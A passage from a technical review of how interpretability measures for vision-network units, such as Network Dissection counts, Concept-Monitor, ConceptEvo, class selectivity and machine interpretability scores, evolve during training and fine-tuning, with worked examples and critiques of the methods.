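which is 1 − 30/40 = 25% for each step of the invented series. Real turnover can be higher. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on Places, 139 of the 256 conv5 units kept their concept, so about 46% changed.

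Wilam's companion paper, *Representational drift in a code model* (2026), defines turnover similarly for the 5% of neurons that respond most to a construct. The set always has 7,373 members, so only its membership can change. Part of the measured turnover is noise. At the first trained checkpoint, two draws of the prompts agreed on 84% of the members, so replacing the prompts alone would produce about 16% turnover. Label turnover has a similar weakness, because a unit that responds almost equally to horses and dogs can change label after a tiny shift in either IoU.

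Measuring turnover also requires recognising the same unit at both checkpoints. This is easy within one run, because a unit keeps its position in the layer. *TopK Language Models* (2025), for example, follows dimension 894 of layer 22 as it comes to specialise in the word "work". Features learned by a second model have no fixed position if a new second model is trained for each checkpoint. Turnover also cannot be measured between two runs that start from different random weights, because unit 74 in one has no particular relation to unit 74 in the other.

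The cut-off can also make a gradual change look sudden. In a second invented series, ten of a layer's 40 units have an IoU of 0.080 throughout, and the IoU of the other thirty rises by 0.002 from each checkpoint to the next.

| Checkpoint (invented) | IoU of the thirty units | Count above 0.03 | Count above 0.04 | Count above 0.05 | Mean IoU of all 40 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.037 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0.048 |
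| B | 0.039 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0.049 |
| C | 0.041 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 0.051 |
| D | 0.043 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 0.052 |

At the usual cut-off of 0.04, the count quadruples between B and C, as if thirty detectors had formed at once. The count doesn't change at cut-offs of 0.03 or 0.05, so the jump may be an artefact. The mean IoU shows the steady improvement. It should cover every unit in the layer, because the mean over detectors alone would fall from 0.080 to 0.051 between B and C, even though no unit became worse. The ranking of networks is stable across cut-offs, but a jump can still occur at a different checkpoint when the cut-off changes.

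Differences between runs set another limit on what a change in the count can mean. Zhou and colleagues trained three more copies of their AlexNet from different random weights and found similar numbers of detectors in all of them. Khan and colleagues give figures for repeated runs on Places365:

| Network | Accuracy | Interpretable units in the layer studied |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 47.48 ± 0.13% | 106.33 ± 4.04 |
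| ResNet-50 | 49.12 ± 0.44% | 544.4 ± 41.02 |

In relative terms, the count varies roughly ten times as much as accuracy. A rise from 106 to 109 units in a single ResNet-18 run could easily be noise, while the same relative rise in accuracy would be far outside the usual spread. These figures come from the end of training. The spread could be larger in the middle, when one run may be ahead of another.

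### Concept-Monitor

Khan and colleagues built Concept-Monitor to follow units through training automatically. At each checkpoint, it calculates the share of units that are interpretable and sorts them into the six Broden categories. Like any count with a cut-off, this share can jump. When Khan and colleagues varied the threshold on a fully trained ResNet-18, later layers still held more complex concepts for most thresholds, but a very high threshold left some layers with no interpretable units.

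Concept-Monitor also gives every unit a position in a space of meanings, whether or not it reaches the threshold. The text network of CLIP turns each concept word $w_i$ into a vector $f(w_i)$, and the position of unit $n$ is a weighted average of these vectors:

$$u_n = \sum_i \lambda_i^n f(w_i), \qquad \lambda_i^n = \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}_i^n/T}}{\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}_j^n/T}}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}_i^n$ is the scorer's similarity between the unit and the word, and the weights $\lambda_i^n$ add up to 1. A lower temperature $T$ gives more of the weight to the most similar words. Suppose a unit has similarities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.20 with three words. At $T$ = 0.01 the weights are 0.88, 0.12 and almost zero, while at $T$ = 0.5 they are 0.36, 0.35 and 0.29. Weights this even put nearly every unit in the same place. Khan and colleagues used 0.01 for their main run because it made the changes in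 position during training most visible.

To measure how varied the units' concepts are, they defined the anchor distance. The researcher chooses a set $A$ of words, the anchors, that a good network should represent, and the program finds the nearest unit to each:

$$d_{\mathrm{anchor}} = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{i=1}^{|A|} \min_j \lVert u_j - f(a_i) \rVert_2$$

In most experiments, the anchors were all the Broden labels. The distance is low when every anchor has a unit close to it, and high when the units cluster together and leave many anchors far from any unit. It ended lower in a normal run than in a failed one.

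The anchor distance has no cut-off, so it doesn't jump when a unit drifts across 0.04. But it depends only on the nearest unit to each anchor, so a layer could lose nine of its ten lamp detectors without changing the term for "lamp". The distance can also improve while the count falls. Khan and colleagues trained some ResNet-50 networks with an added penalty on the anchor distance, which reduced it from 0.31 to 0.27. By that measure the units had become more varied, but the number of interpretable units fell from 544 to 361.

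### ConceptEvo

ConceptEvo, the earlier method of Park and colleagues, places units according to the images that activate them, without using words. It works in three steps:

1. It takes one fully trained network as a base and collects the ten images that most activate each unit. It then trains a vector for each unit, so that units with images in common have similar vectors and randomly paired units do not.
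2. It trains a vector for each image, so that the average over a unit's ten images comes close to the unit's own vector.
3. For any other checkpoint or network, it finds each unit's ten images and averages their vectors.

Only the third step is repeated for each new checkpoint. The resulting positions have no names, so people have to look at the images and describe what the images have in common. Park and colleagues tested the groupings with 260 participants, who saw image patches from six units at a time, five from one group and one random, and chose the ones that belonged together. They scored 0.90 for units of the base network and 0.86 for units from different networks and epochs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

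Khan and colleagues object that this approach needs new training whenever the base network or the probe images change, and that human descriptions don't scale to large networks. Both objections seem fair for a long series of checkpoints. But ConceptEvo can place a unit whose concept is not on any word list, though less directly if no unit of the base network responds strongly to that unit's images.

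Park and colleagues measure variety with differential entropy, which is higher when the units' positions are more spread out. In a well-trained VGG16, the entropy was 1.10 at epoch 0, 1.90 at epoch 5, 2.06 at epoch 21 and 2.09 at epoch 207, so most of the increase came in the first five epochs.

ConceptEvo can also estimate whether a unit's change matters to the classifier, which a count cannot do. It measures the importance of a change for a class as the share of that class's images for which moving the layer's activations in the direction of the change would raise the class score. One VGG16 unit changed from detecting orange circles to detecting hands, and this change had an importance of 92% for the bow-tie class, where most images show a person wearing the tie. To check the estimates, Park and colleagues put earlier activation maps back into later checkpoints. Reversing the quarter of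 changes with the highest importance lowered training accuracy more than reversing a random quarter.

### The cost of each checkpoint

ConceptEvo needs less than an hour for each checkpoint with 120,000 images and one A6000 graphics card, after up to three and a half hours of preparation. An epoch of training takes 1.56 hours for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, so the method could keep pace with one checkpoint per epoch. The computation Concept-Monitor needs depends mainly on the scorer, and is far lower with CLIP-Dissect than with Network Dissection. Khan and colleagues added the anchor distance to the loss, which meant scoring at every training step. Broden required too much computation for this, so they used the current batch of training images and accepted noisier positions.

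Detector counts need far less storage than Wilam's record, which takes 27.6 GB for a typical checkpoint and about two terabytes in all. The IoUs of 256 units with 1,197 concepts are 306,432 numbers, or about 1.2 MB at four bytes each. A researcher who saves all these values at every checkpoint, instead of only the top labels, can later try other cut-offs or recalculate the turnover without running the network again.

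## When units appear, in training from scratch and in fine-tuning

The first series of counts over a training run dates from 2017. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet on Places205 and ran Network Dissection on conv5 at each checkpoint. They plotted the number of unique detectors in each Broden category alongside validation accuracy.

### The AlexNet series

Object and part detectors start to appear at about 10,000 iterations, about 3% of the way through the standard run of 300,000. At 256 images per iteration, the network has by then processed 2.56 million images, slightly more than one epoch. The plot makes the start look later because its iteration axis is logarithmic, and the first 10,000 iterations take up almost three quarters of the distance to 300,000.

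Zhou and colleagues give no table of values for the series, but their other results indicate roughly where the curves begin and end. Accuracy should start near the 0.5% expected from guessing, and the three retrained copies of the network reached about 50.0%. The closest figure for objects is the 40 unique detectors in the workshop paper's Places network. Zhou, Bau and colleagues' workshop slides, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, describe that network as trained on 365 categories. If the Places205 network ended at a similar level, it gained detectors for about 40 kinds of object after iteration 10,000, while its accuracy rose by about 50 percentage points over the whole run.

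The plot continues well past the standard 300,000 iterations, marked by a red line. One version of the figure gives the full length as 3,000,000 iterations (about 314 epochs), and an earlier version gives 2,400,000 (about 251 epochs). Zhou and colleagues do not discuss how the counts or the accuracy change after the red line. This extension would be a good place to check whether the two diverge, since a network that trains for many more epochs can keep fitting its training images more closely without improving on new ones.

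The evidence that count and accuracy rise together in this run comes only from the plotted curves. Zhou and colleagues calculate no correlation coefficient. In the workshop paper, they start to comment on the relation, but the sentence that begins "From the plot with the validation accuracy," is unfinished.

A correlation coefficient would probably have been high but uninformative, because many other quantities also rise during training. Comparing the changes between neighbouring checkpoints would be more informative. If detectors and accuracy are closely linked, the intervals with the largest gains in accuracy should also have the most new detectors. The late appearance of object detectors already limits how close the link can be, since any accuracy the network gained in its first 10,000 iterations came while few or no object and part detectors were above the cut-off.

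Some units may have been moving towards their concepts for thousands of iterations before they reached it.

### Histories of single units

To see what individual units did before and after they became detectors, Zhou and colleagues also followed six conv5 units through the run. The early detector of snowy mountains was unit 138. At iteration 2,446, when it had this label, the network had seen about 626,000 images, a quarter of an epoch. That is well before the general start of object and part detectors. The label is probably one of Broden's scene labels, since Places has a scene category of that name, in which case the unit is no exception. (On the project page of Bau and colleagues, unit 138 of a Places205 AlexNet detects heads, presumably because the page shows a different trained copy.)

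Two other units changed concept during training, unit 74 from roads to cars and unit 108 from roads to airplanes. The likely reason is that cars stand on roads and airplanes on runways, which look much like roads. A unit that responds to grey asphalt would match "road" first, and training could then narrow its response to the vehicles found there.

Neither change moves a unit to another category, because "road" counts as an object in Broden. The slides, for example, list one conv5 unit as "road (object)", with an IoU of 0.15, and another as "car (object)", with an IoU of 0.13. The switch from road to car therefore leaves the number of object detectors unchanged.

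Zhou and colleagues report no evidence that units move from one category to another during training. They write that conv5 units do not become texture or material detectors before they become object or part detectors. On the project page for the same research, Bau and colleagues instead write that units change from detecting "low-level patterns or visually simple concepts" to detecting more complex ones. Their example is again the road unit that becomes a car unit, which fits both descriptions. They give no example of a unit that starts by detecting a low-level pattern, and that part of their statement conflicts with the paper.

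### Whether textures come before objects

In 2023, contrary to the 2017 paper, Khan and colleagues found that texture and pattern units appeared before object and scene units. They used Concept-Monitor to follow a ResNet-18 while it trained on Places365, and described three checkpoints. At the first, after one epoch, layer 4 had no interpretable object or scene units. The units they examined responded to lines, patterns and textures; unit 168, for instance, had the label "zigzagged". By the later checkpoints, layer 4 had units for objects and scenes, while layers 2 and 3 kept a larger share of texture and colour units to the end.

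Most of the change happened early. Units 114 and 168 had reached their final positions in the space of meanings by the second checkpoint and stayed close to them for the remaining 30 or so epochs. Khan and colleagues describe this as a correlation between the stage of training and the number of interpretable units. They also set out to study accuracy, but they report only the final accuracy for this run, so their three checkpoints show how the count changes with time but not with accuracy.

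The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the order of categories.

| | AlexNet series | Concept-Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Network and layer | AlexNet, conv5 | ResNet-18, layer 4 |
| Training images | 2,448,873 in 205 categories | 365,000 in 365 categories |
| Length of the run | 300,000 iterations (76.8 million images processed) | 40 epochs (14.6 million images processed) |
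| Final accuracy | 50.0% | 47.5% |
| Scorer | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
| Quantity plotted | number of different concepts | percentage of units |

To shorten training, Khan and colleagues kept only 1,000 images for each of the 365 categories, so their first Concept-Monitor checkpoint, after one epoch, comes at 365,000 images, or about 1,426 iterations. The ResNet-18 had no object detectors at that point, and the AlexNet had practically none either. The AlexNet's first object detectors appeared after 2.56 million images, which the ResNet-18 reached in about seven epochs. The ResNet-18 had object detectors by its second checkpoint, after eleven epochs, or four million images. Networks with different architectures and learning rates may not develop at the same pace per image, but the absence of object detectors at the first checkpoint is consistent with the AlexNet series. The results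 still differ on what the units do before they detect objects. The ResNet-18's units detect textures, while the AlexNet's apparently match nothing well enough to count.

A hundred units that all respond to lined patterns add only one to a plot of unique detectors, but they sharply raise a plot of the percentage of concept-aligned units. Khan and colleagues found their units clustered around the word "texture" at the first checkpoint, which is when the two plots would differ most. Many similar texture units could therefore have appeared early in the AlexNet's training and then disappeared with almost no effect on the curves. The histories of the six units might have shown this, but six out of 256 is a small sample, particularly if Zhou and colleagues picked them because their final concepts were clear.

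**The scorer.** Network Dissection is also likely to miss a unit that responds to repeated patterns in general. Suppose that the 47 Broden textures are equally common and that each fills its images, so that a texture covers a share $p = 1/47$, or 2.1%, of the scored pixels. If the unit's mask covers a share $q$ of those pixels and falls evenly on all the textures, its IoU with any one of them is

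$$\frac{pq}{p + q - pq} \le p \approx 0.021$$

The unit cannot reach 0.04 however large its mask is. If the mask covered 3% of the pixels, about 6.6% of it would have to fall on a single texture, three times an even share. CLIP-Dissect has no such limit and may well assign a pattern's name to a unit that is most active on patterned images. A barely trained unit could therefore count as a texture detector under CLIP-Dissect and go uncounted under Network Dissection. Raters also rejected most of Network Dissection's texture labels at conv5, so the texture curve is among the least reliable parts of the 2017 plot.

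CLIP-Dissect's known mistakes do not easily explain the result, since calling a stripe detector "zebra", for example, would hide an early texture unit. But Khan and colleagues used cosine cubed, a variant of cosine similarity, instead of SoftWPMI for this run, so SoftWPMI's accuracy on units with known meanings does not apply here.

They repeated the analysis with Network Dissection and with MILAN and considered their observations consistent across all three scorers. For these checks they describe how the same three units move through the space of meanings. The units start together, in a cluster with Network Dissection and in the centre with MILAN, and then move towards their final concepts.

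Units starting close together is weaker evidence than it seems that they began as texture detectors. A unit that matches no particular concept ends up near the average of the whole vocabulary. If an early unit has an IoU of 0.03 for its best concept and 0.01 for each of the other 1,196, the best concept receives only about 0.6% of the weight at a temperature of 0.01. Every such unit therefore lands in nearly the same place, whatever its best concept is. The checks support the finding that units become more distinct from one another during training, but they cannot confirm that the units began as texture detectors.

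**Architecture.** A ResNet adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output. Before the last blocks have learned much, layer 4 may therefore mostly pass on the simpler patterns that earlier layers detect, and its units would be scored as detectors of those patterns. AlexNet has no such shortcuts, so a poorly trained conv5 would scramble the patterns instead. ResNets also use batch normalisation, which lowers the number of detectors and was not used in this series' AlexNet. Architecture could therefore cause a real difference in the order of categories, and neither experiment rules that out.

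Of these explanations, the counting rule and the scorer seem the most important, because either could produce the disagreement even if the units in both networks developed the same way. Running both scorers on the same early checkpoints of one network, and reporting total as well as unique counts, would show how much of the disagreement comes from these two choices.

A few units support the progression from simple to complex concepts, such as the VGG16 unit that switched from detecting orange circles to detecting hands. But Khan and colleagues also found a network in which the progression stalled. They trained two copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, one in the ordinary way and one on images altered to cause errors. The two copies had similar mixes of concepts at first but diverged after epoch 5. By epoch 10, the ordinary copy had many units that detected one of the ten classes, such as cars,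 while the other still relied on colours and simple patterns. More training alone does not turn texture and colour units into object units, and whether they change seems to depend on which features are useful for the task.

### Fine-tuning between ImageNet and Places

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished network on a new task. This can separate the count from accuracy, because a network that already has dozens of detectors can still perform very poorly on the new task. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an AlexNet from ImageNet to Places and from Places to ImageNet, and applied Network Dissection to conv5 at successive checkpoints.

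When the ImageNet network learned to classify places, its number of unique object detectors first fell and then kept rising. The number slowly declined in the Places network as it learned to classify ImageNet objects. The figures for networks trained from scratch, in Zhou and colleagues' workshop paper, help explain these changes.

| | From ImageNet to Places | From Places to ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
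| Unique object detectors typical of the old dataset | 21 | 40 |
| Path of the count during fine-tuning | falls, then rises | declines slowly |
| Unique object detectors typical of the new dataset | 40 | 21 |
| Conv5 units that kept their concept | 139 of 256 | 135 of 256 |

In both runs, the count eventually moves towards the level usual for the new dataset. Accuracy, by contrast, should start near chance, at about 0.3% for 365 categories and 0.1% for 1000, because the two datasets have different categories and the network needs a new output layer. Zhou and colleagues report that, in both directions, accuracy then climbed faster than in training from scratch and ended at almost the same level.

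When the network trained on Places was fine-tuned on ImageNet, its accuracy rose substantially while the number of different objects it detected fell. This is direct evidence against the count following accuracy within a run as a general rule, and it comes from the same study as the curves that suggested the rule. Fine-tuning from ImageNet to Places is a less clear exception. The count fell while the network was improving fastest, then recovered later. Since accuracy converged quickly and the count "kept increasing", some of the new detectors probably formed when there was little accuracy left to gain.

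Part of the decline may come from counting only unique detectors. Several units of the Places network became dog detectors during fine-tuning, as expected given the many dog breeds among the ImageNet categories. If a lamp detector, a bed detector and a car detector all become dog detectors, the total number of object detectors stays at three, but the number of unique ones drops to one. In the opposite direction, a surplus dog detector that becomes a horse detector adds a new object without removing an old one. The total probably fell too, since an AlexNet trained from scratch on ImageNet has 49 object detectors and one trained on Places has 81, but not necessarily at the same rate.

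The histories of single units also suggest why the count dipped before it rose. Unit 15 of the ImageNet network detected white dogs. During fine-tuning on Places, its best label changed to "white", then to "crystalline", and finally to "waterfall". "White" is a colour and "crystalline" is a texture, so for a while the unit did not count as an object detector. If many units stopped detecting their old objects before they began detecting new ones, the number of object detectors would fall for a time. Units 136 and 144 changed more directly, from dogs to horses and cows, which appear in Places categories such as pasture and corral.

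Unit 15 also clearly matched a colour and a texture before it matched a more complex concept, a progression that Zhou and colleagues did not find in training from scratch. In the workshop paper, they describe another such unit, which matched "green" before fine-tuning and a baseball field afterwards. Conv5 units in an AlexNet can evidently change from one category of concept to another. This makes it somewhat more plausible that some units in the original series did so unnoticed, although a unit that is losing an old concept may behave differently from one that has never had any.

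Zhou and colleagues found that 54.4% of units kept their concept in fine-tuning from ImageNet to Places, and 52.7% did from Places to ImageNet. The number of units that changed was therefore similar in the two runs, 117 and 121, even though the object count went up in one and down in the other.

These shares are hard to judge without a baseline. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many units would change their best label if the network kept training on its old dataset. Some would, since units often switched labels several times before they settled. The 256 units also probably include many that scored below 0.04 throughout, because the comparison sorts every unit in the layer by whether it kept its concept, and labels with such low scores can change easily.

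When a unit changed concept, the new concept usually had something in common with the old one. Zhou and colleagues compared the two concepts for each of the 117 units that changed between ImageNet and Places, and sorted the units by what the concepts shared.

| What the old and new concepts share | Units |
|---|---|
| A similar shape | 47 |
| A similar texture | 31 |
| Similar colours | 18 |
| A similar type of object | 13 |
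| No clear similarity | 8 |

For 96 of the 117 units (82%), the link between the old and new labels is shape, texture or colour. A white dog and a waterfall, for example, are both white and have a fine, irregular texture. Fine-tuning seems to keep much of the visual pattern that a unit responds to while adjusting which objects or scenes it picks out. That would help explain why fine-tuning converges faster than training from scratch. It also means that a change of label can overstate the change in what a unit responds to.

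### Fine-tuning on retinal photographs

Khan and colleagues tried a task much further from the original one, classifying photographs of the retina by signs of diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the eye. They took a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet, added a linear output layer and trained it on this task, reaching a final accuracy of 72.77%. They scored layer 4 with CLIP-Dissect, using the Broden images and labels, and described the network at epochs 0, 5 and 29.

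At the start, the units covered many complex concepts, as expected after training on ImageNet. As training went on, the number of object and scene units decreased, while the number of texture and material units stayed the same or increased. By epoch 29, most of the interpretable units were texture units, and the units with the clearest concepts responded to dots and similar patterns. Khan and colleagues found the reverse order on Places365, where textures came first and objects later.

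The reversal makes sense for this task. A retinal photograph contains no beds, cars or dogs, and the signs of disease include small dots and changes in texture. Detectors for such objects don't help the classifier, so training does not favor keeping them. A fall in the number of object detectors would be a bad sign in a scene classifier, but here it accompanied learning that Khan and colleagues regard as normal.

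The units also became slightly more alike. The average distance between pairs of units in the space of meanings fell from 0.735 to 0.726, and the anchor distance, which decreases when a network covers more of the Broden concepts, rose. But the drop in average distance is only about 1% and comes from one run, so it may be within the usual variation between runs. The shift between categories is stronger evidence than this drop.

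Both measures describe how the units respond to everyday photographs. Broden has no images of retinas and no labels for haemorrhages or damaged vessels, so a unit that had learned to detect small haemorrhages very well might be counted as a dot detector, or not counted at all. With a probe set of labelled retinal photographs, the number of concept-aligned units might well have risen over the same 30 epochs.

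## Measures that peak early and fall while accuracy rises

When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a Places network on ImageNet, accuracy rose while the number of object detectors fell, but the network had learned its detectors on an earlier task. Later experiments found a similar pattern in networks trained from random weights, though they measured how strongly units favour one output class, or how easily a person could tell what a unit responds to, rather than counting detectors. Both measures peaked within about the first epoch.

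### Class selectivity in a ResNet-50

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, trained ten copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs. After every epoch, they measured each unit's responses to the 50,000 validation images. They averaged the activation map over all positions and then over all images of a class, which gave one mean response per class. The class selectivity index compares the highest of these means, $\mu_{\max}$, with the mean response to all the other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$:

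$$\mathrm{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max} + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is one millionth and only prevents division by zero when a unit is dead. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to a single class. A unit with a mean response of 4 to its preferred class and 1 to the others has an index of (4 − 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6.

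Ranadive and colleagues found that selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch in all four of the network's modules (groups of layers, numbered 4 to 7 from input to output). In modules 4 to 6 it then dropped over the next three to five epochs, while accuracy was still rising, and slowly settled. In module 7, next to the output, it stayed high. They had thought selectivity would most likely develop as accuracy does, rising quickly and then levelling off. The last column of the table converts the final selectivity index into the response that a unit with that index gives to other classes.

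| Module | After the first epoch | Approximate final index | Response to other classes, as a share of the response to the preferred class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | quick fall | 0.2 to 0.3 | 54% to 67% |
| 6 | quick fall | 0.4 | 43% |
| 7 | stays high | 0.7 | 18% |

Ranadive and colleagues also saved the network ten times per epoch at the start of training. Selectivity had risen by 2,000 batches of 128 images, about a fifth of an epoch, and began to settle after a few thousand more. Khan and colleagues' first trained checkpoint comes after a full epoch, and a series like theirs would miss the highest values.

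Not all ResNets show the early peak. In ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, selectivity rose early only in modules 6 and 7, though it ended at about the same levels as in ResNet-50. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the smaller networks may differ because they have fewer layers and channels.

Their explanation of the peak is tentative. They compared how different layers represent the same images and found that module 4 was very similar to the last layers in the first few epochs and much less so afterwards. The network may therefore start out as an almost linear system, in which the last layers receive crude class-selective signals from the early ones through connections that skip blocks. As the layers become more different, the early ones no longer have to supply these signals.

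### Whether training needs the early peak

Ranadive and colleagues tested whether selective units matter more at some stages of training than at others. At different epochs, they set more and more of a module's units to zero, either starting with the most selective or in random order. Removing the most selective units first did more harm early in training than later, most clearly in module 6 and least clearly in module 5. Random removal did about the same harm at every epoch.

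The selective units therefore matter more early in training than they do later. In modules 4 to 6, however, removing random units did more harm than removing selective ones at every epoch, including those of the peak. The network depended more on its selective units than on others only in module 7, as one would expect in layers that prepare the final classification.

A stronger test is to prevent the peak. Leavitt and Morcos had designed a penalty for this purpose in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), and Ranadive and colleagues added it to the loss:

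$$\text{loss} = \text{CE} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here CE is the ordinary classification loss and $\mu_{SI}$ is the mean selectivity index of the penalized layers, in this case those of modules 4 to 6. When $\alpha$ is negative, the loss increases with selectivity, so training pushes selectivity down. The main experiments used $\alpha = -20$.

| When the penalty was on | Accuracy compared with ordinary training |
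|---|---|
| From epoch 0 onward | much lower, with no recovery in 60 epochs |
| First four epochs only | lower at first, recovered by about epoch 20 |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onward | almost the same |

Applying the penalty from epoch 0 lowered training accuracy as well as validation accuracy, so the network had trouble fitting even the training images. Milder penalties had less effect. An $\alpha$ of −1 made little difference whenever it started, but at −5 the early start was already worse than the late one. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 also did worse with the penalty from epoch 0 than from epoch 5, even though their early layers have no clear peak to suppress.

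Ranadive and colleagues conclude that class selectivity is necessary during a critical period, and that the selective units in the early and middle layers of a finished network are vestiges of that period. The recovery in the second row weakens the idea of a critical period. A network that missed the first four epochs of selectivity still caught up, perhaps because it went through the selective phase late. The results better fit the narrower claim that a network cannot easily begin to learn while its selectivity is suppressed.

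Even this claim depends on the penalty having no other harmful effects, which is doubtful at such a strength. A network that guesses among 1000 classes has a classification loss of ln 1000, or 6.9. If the mean index were 0.3, the penalty would add 6.0, nearly as much as the classification loss. A penalty that large could disrupt the training of random weights in many ways. Pushing selectivity up in the first epochs, with an $\alpha$ between 1 and 20, also lowered accuracy. Ranadive and colleagues take this as a sign that the network normally learns roughly the right amount of selectivity, but accuracy would also fall if any strong extra term in the loss did harm at that stage.

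### Class selectivity and concept alignment

A fall in class selectivity doesn't imply a fall in the number of concept-aligned units. The index uses only the class labels of whole photographs, while the IoU depends on where in a photograph the unit is active. Lamps appear in the background of many ImageNet categories, so the mean response of a unit that detects lamps perfectly might differ little between those classes. The unit would have a modest selectivity index but a high IoU with "lamp". Conversely, a unit that responds to wool, grass and wooden fences might have an index near 1 for a class of sheep without matching any one concept.

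The two measures could also move in opposite directions in the same unit. Suppose a unit favours photographs of buses after the first epoch and later becomes a wheel detector, which helps to recognise buses, bicycles and tractors. Its class selectivity falls while its IoU with "wheel" rises. Something like this may be typical of concept-aligned units, because in the VGG-16 scene classifier that Bau and colleagues studied, units important for many scene classes matched concepts better than units important for one class or none.

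Ranadive and colleagues' curves are therefore compatible with the AlexNet series, in which the number of object detectors grew. But they show that a property of single units can change direction within a few epochs while accuracy keeps rising, and that layers of the same network can differ in whether this happens.

### The machine interpretability score

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, measured something closer to concept alignment, namely whether a person could learn from examples what a unit responds to. They automated a task that earlier researchers had given to human participants. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, followed by two new images, and has to choose the one that activates the unit more. The machine interpretability score replaces the participant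 in three steps:

1. The program takes the 200 most and 200 least activating images from the ImageNet training set and divides them into 20 tasks. Each task has nine strong examples $E^+$, nine weak examples $E^-$, a strong test image $q^+$ and a weak test image $q^-$.
2. DreamSim, a model trained to judge the similarity of images as people do, compares the test images with the examples. The average similarity between a test image $q$ and a set of examples $E$ is $s(q, E)$.
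3. The program computes the probability of a correct choice,

$$p = \sigma\Bigl(\alpha\bigl[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\,\bigr]\Bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The expression in square brackets is large when the strong test image resembles the strong examples and the weak one resembles the weak examples. The parameter $\alpha$, unrelated to the penalty strength above, is the only one that Zimmermann and colleagues fitted to human answers, and they used just 5% of the rated units to do so. A unit's score is the mean of $p$ over its 20 tasks. A score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing.

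The human answers came from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), an earlier study by Zimmermann, Brendel and Thomas Klein. They collected more than 130,000 responses, each with a choice, a confidence rating and a reaction time. They also tried to predict a unit's interpretability from its activations alone, but neither the contrast within its activation maps nor the rarity of its activations was meaningfully related to how well people understood it.

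The new score did much better, correlating at 0.80 with the human scores over the 767 rated units. The human scores are noisy because each rests on about 30 answers, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82. When scores were averaged over each network, the correlation was 0.98. Replacing DreamSim with two older similarity models lowered the unit-level correlation to 0.50 and 0.70.

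They then tested predictions about units that nobody had rated. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units from a GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, and recruited 236 people to do the task. The high-scoring units had an average machine score of 0.99, and the low-scoring ones averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. People's results came close to these values, and randomly chosen units fell in between.

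Unlike a detector count, the score doesn't assign concepts to units, so it can't distinguish a layer with forty kinds of detector from one with forty lamp detectors. It also needs no list of concepts, so a unit can get full credit even if nobody has named its pattern. Each unit's score is based on 400 images out of more than a million, all from the extremes of the unit's range. Like ratings of top images, the score can't show what the unit does in between.

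### The score over 100 epochs

Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs and recorded its accuracy and the average score of its units after every epoch. They could do this because scoring all of a network's units takes less than an hour on one graphics card on average.

The untrained network's average interpretability score was already above 0.5, and its units seemed to depend heavily on colour. During the first epoch the average rose to about 0.93, higher than that of any of the 835 finished models in the study. It then declined over the remaining 99 epochs while accuracy rose. The score has a strong negative relation with accuracy if the first points are left out, but those points matter to whether interpretability follows accuracy, because both rose in the first epoch.

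The increase in the first epoch came mostly from the later layers, while the early layers didn't improve. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that a network can improve fastest at first by learning simple detectors for colours and shapes, because colours and shapes are weakly linked to some classes. Blue, for example, makes a fish more likely. They propose that further training replaces these detectors with more complex ones that people find harder to understand. As support, they show units whose scores fell especially far. These units' top images share an obvious visual feature after the first epoch, but what they have in common is less clear after the last.

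This hypothesis would also reconcile the falling score with the rising count in the AlexNet series. A unit that detects blue is easy to understand, so it scores highly, but Network Dissection's IoU cut-off makes it hard for colour detectors to be counted. If the unit later detects a kind of animal in certain surroundings, the number of object detectors may rise while the average score falls. The hypothesis also fits Khan and colleagues' observation that texture and pattern units appear before object units. Testing it would require running a concept scorer on the same checkpoints to see which categories the units with falling scores belong to.

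The decline may have other explanations. Zimmermann and colleagues validated the score on finished networks, and nobody has checked it against human ratings at early checkpoints. If DreamSim recognises a shared colour more reliably than a shared abstract theme, the score would exaggerate the decline. The close match with human ratings makes a large error of this kind unlikely for finished networks, but the peak of 0.93 comes from a network after one epoch. The peak also comes from a single run, though the decline lasts too long for noise to be a likely cause.

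Class selectivity and the interpretability score both peak early, but results from the last module suggest that they are different phenomena. Class selectivity stayed high there in Ranadive and colleagues' networks, yet three of the five units that Zimmermann and colleagues chose as examples of a large drop in interpretability come from that module's last block. A unit can evidently keep favouring one class while its top images become harder to summarise.

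### Clarity and redundancy over 400 epochs

A longer experiment in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* used two further measures, clarity and redundancy. For both, a separate vision model (DINOv2) turns the 50 images that most activate each unit into vectors. Clarity is the average similarity between pairs of a unit's images. Redundancy is the similarity between each unit and the other unit most like it, averaged over the layer. The researchers trained four networks on a small subset of ImageNet and measured the layer before the output every 40 epochs.

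| Network | Clarity at epoch 39 | At 119 | At 399 | Redundancy at epoch 39 | At 119 | At 399 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 45.7% | 44.7% | 43.3% | 85.3% | 84.0% | 82.4% |
| ResNet-50 (final value from epoch 199) | 51.2% | 47.3% | 46.6% | 91.6% | 88.8% | 88.4% |
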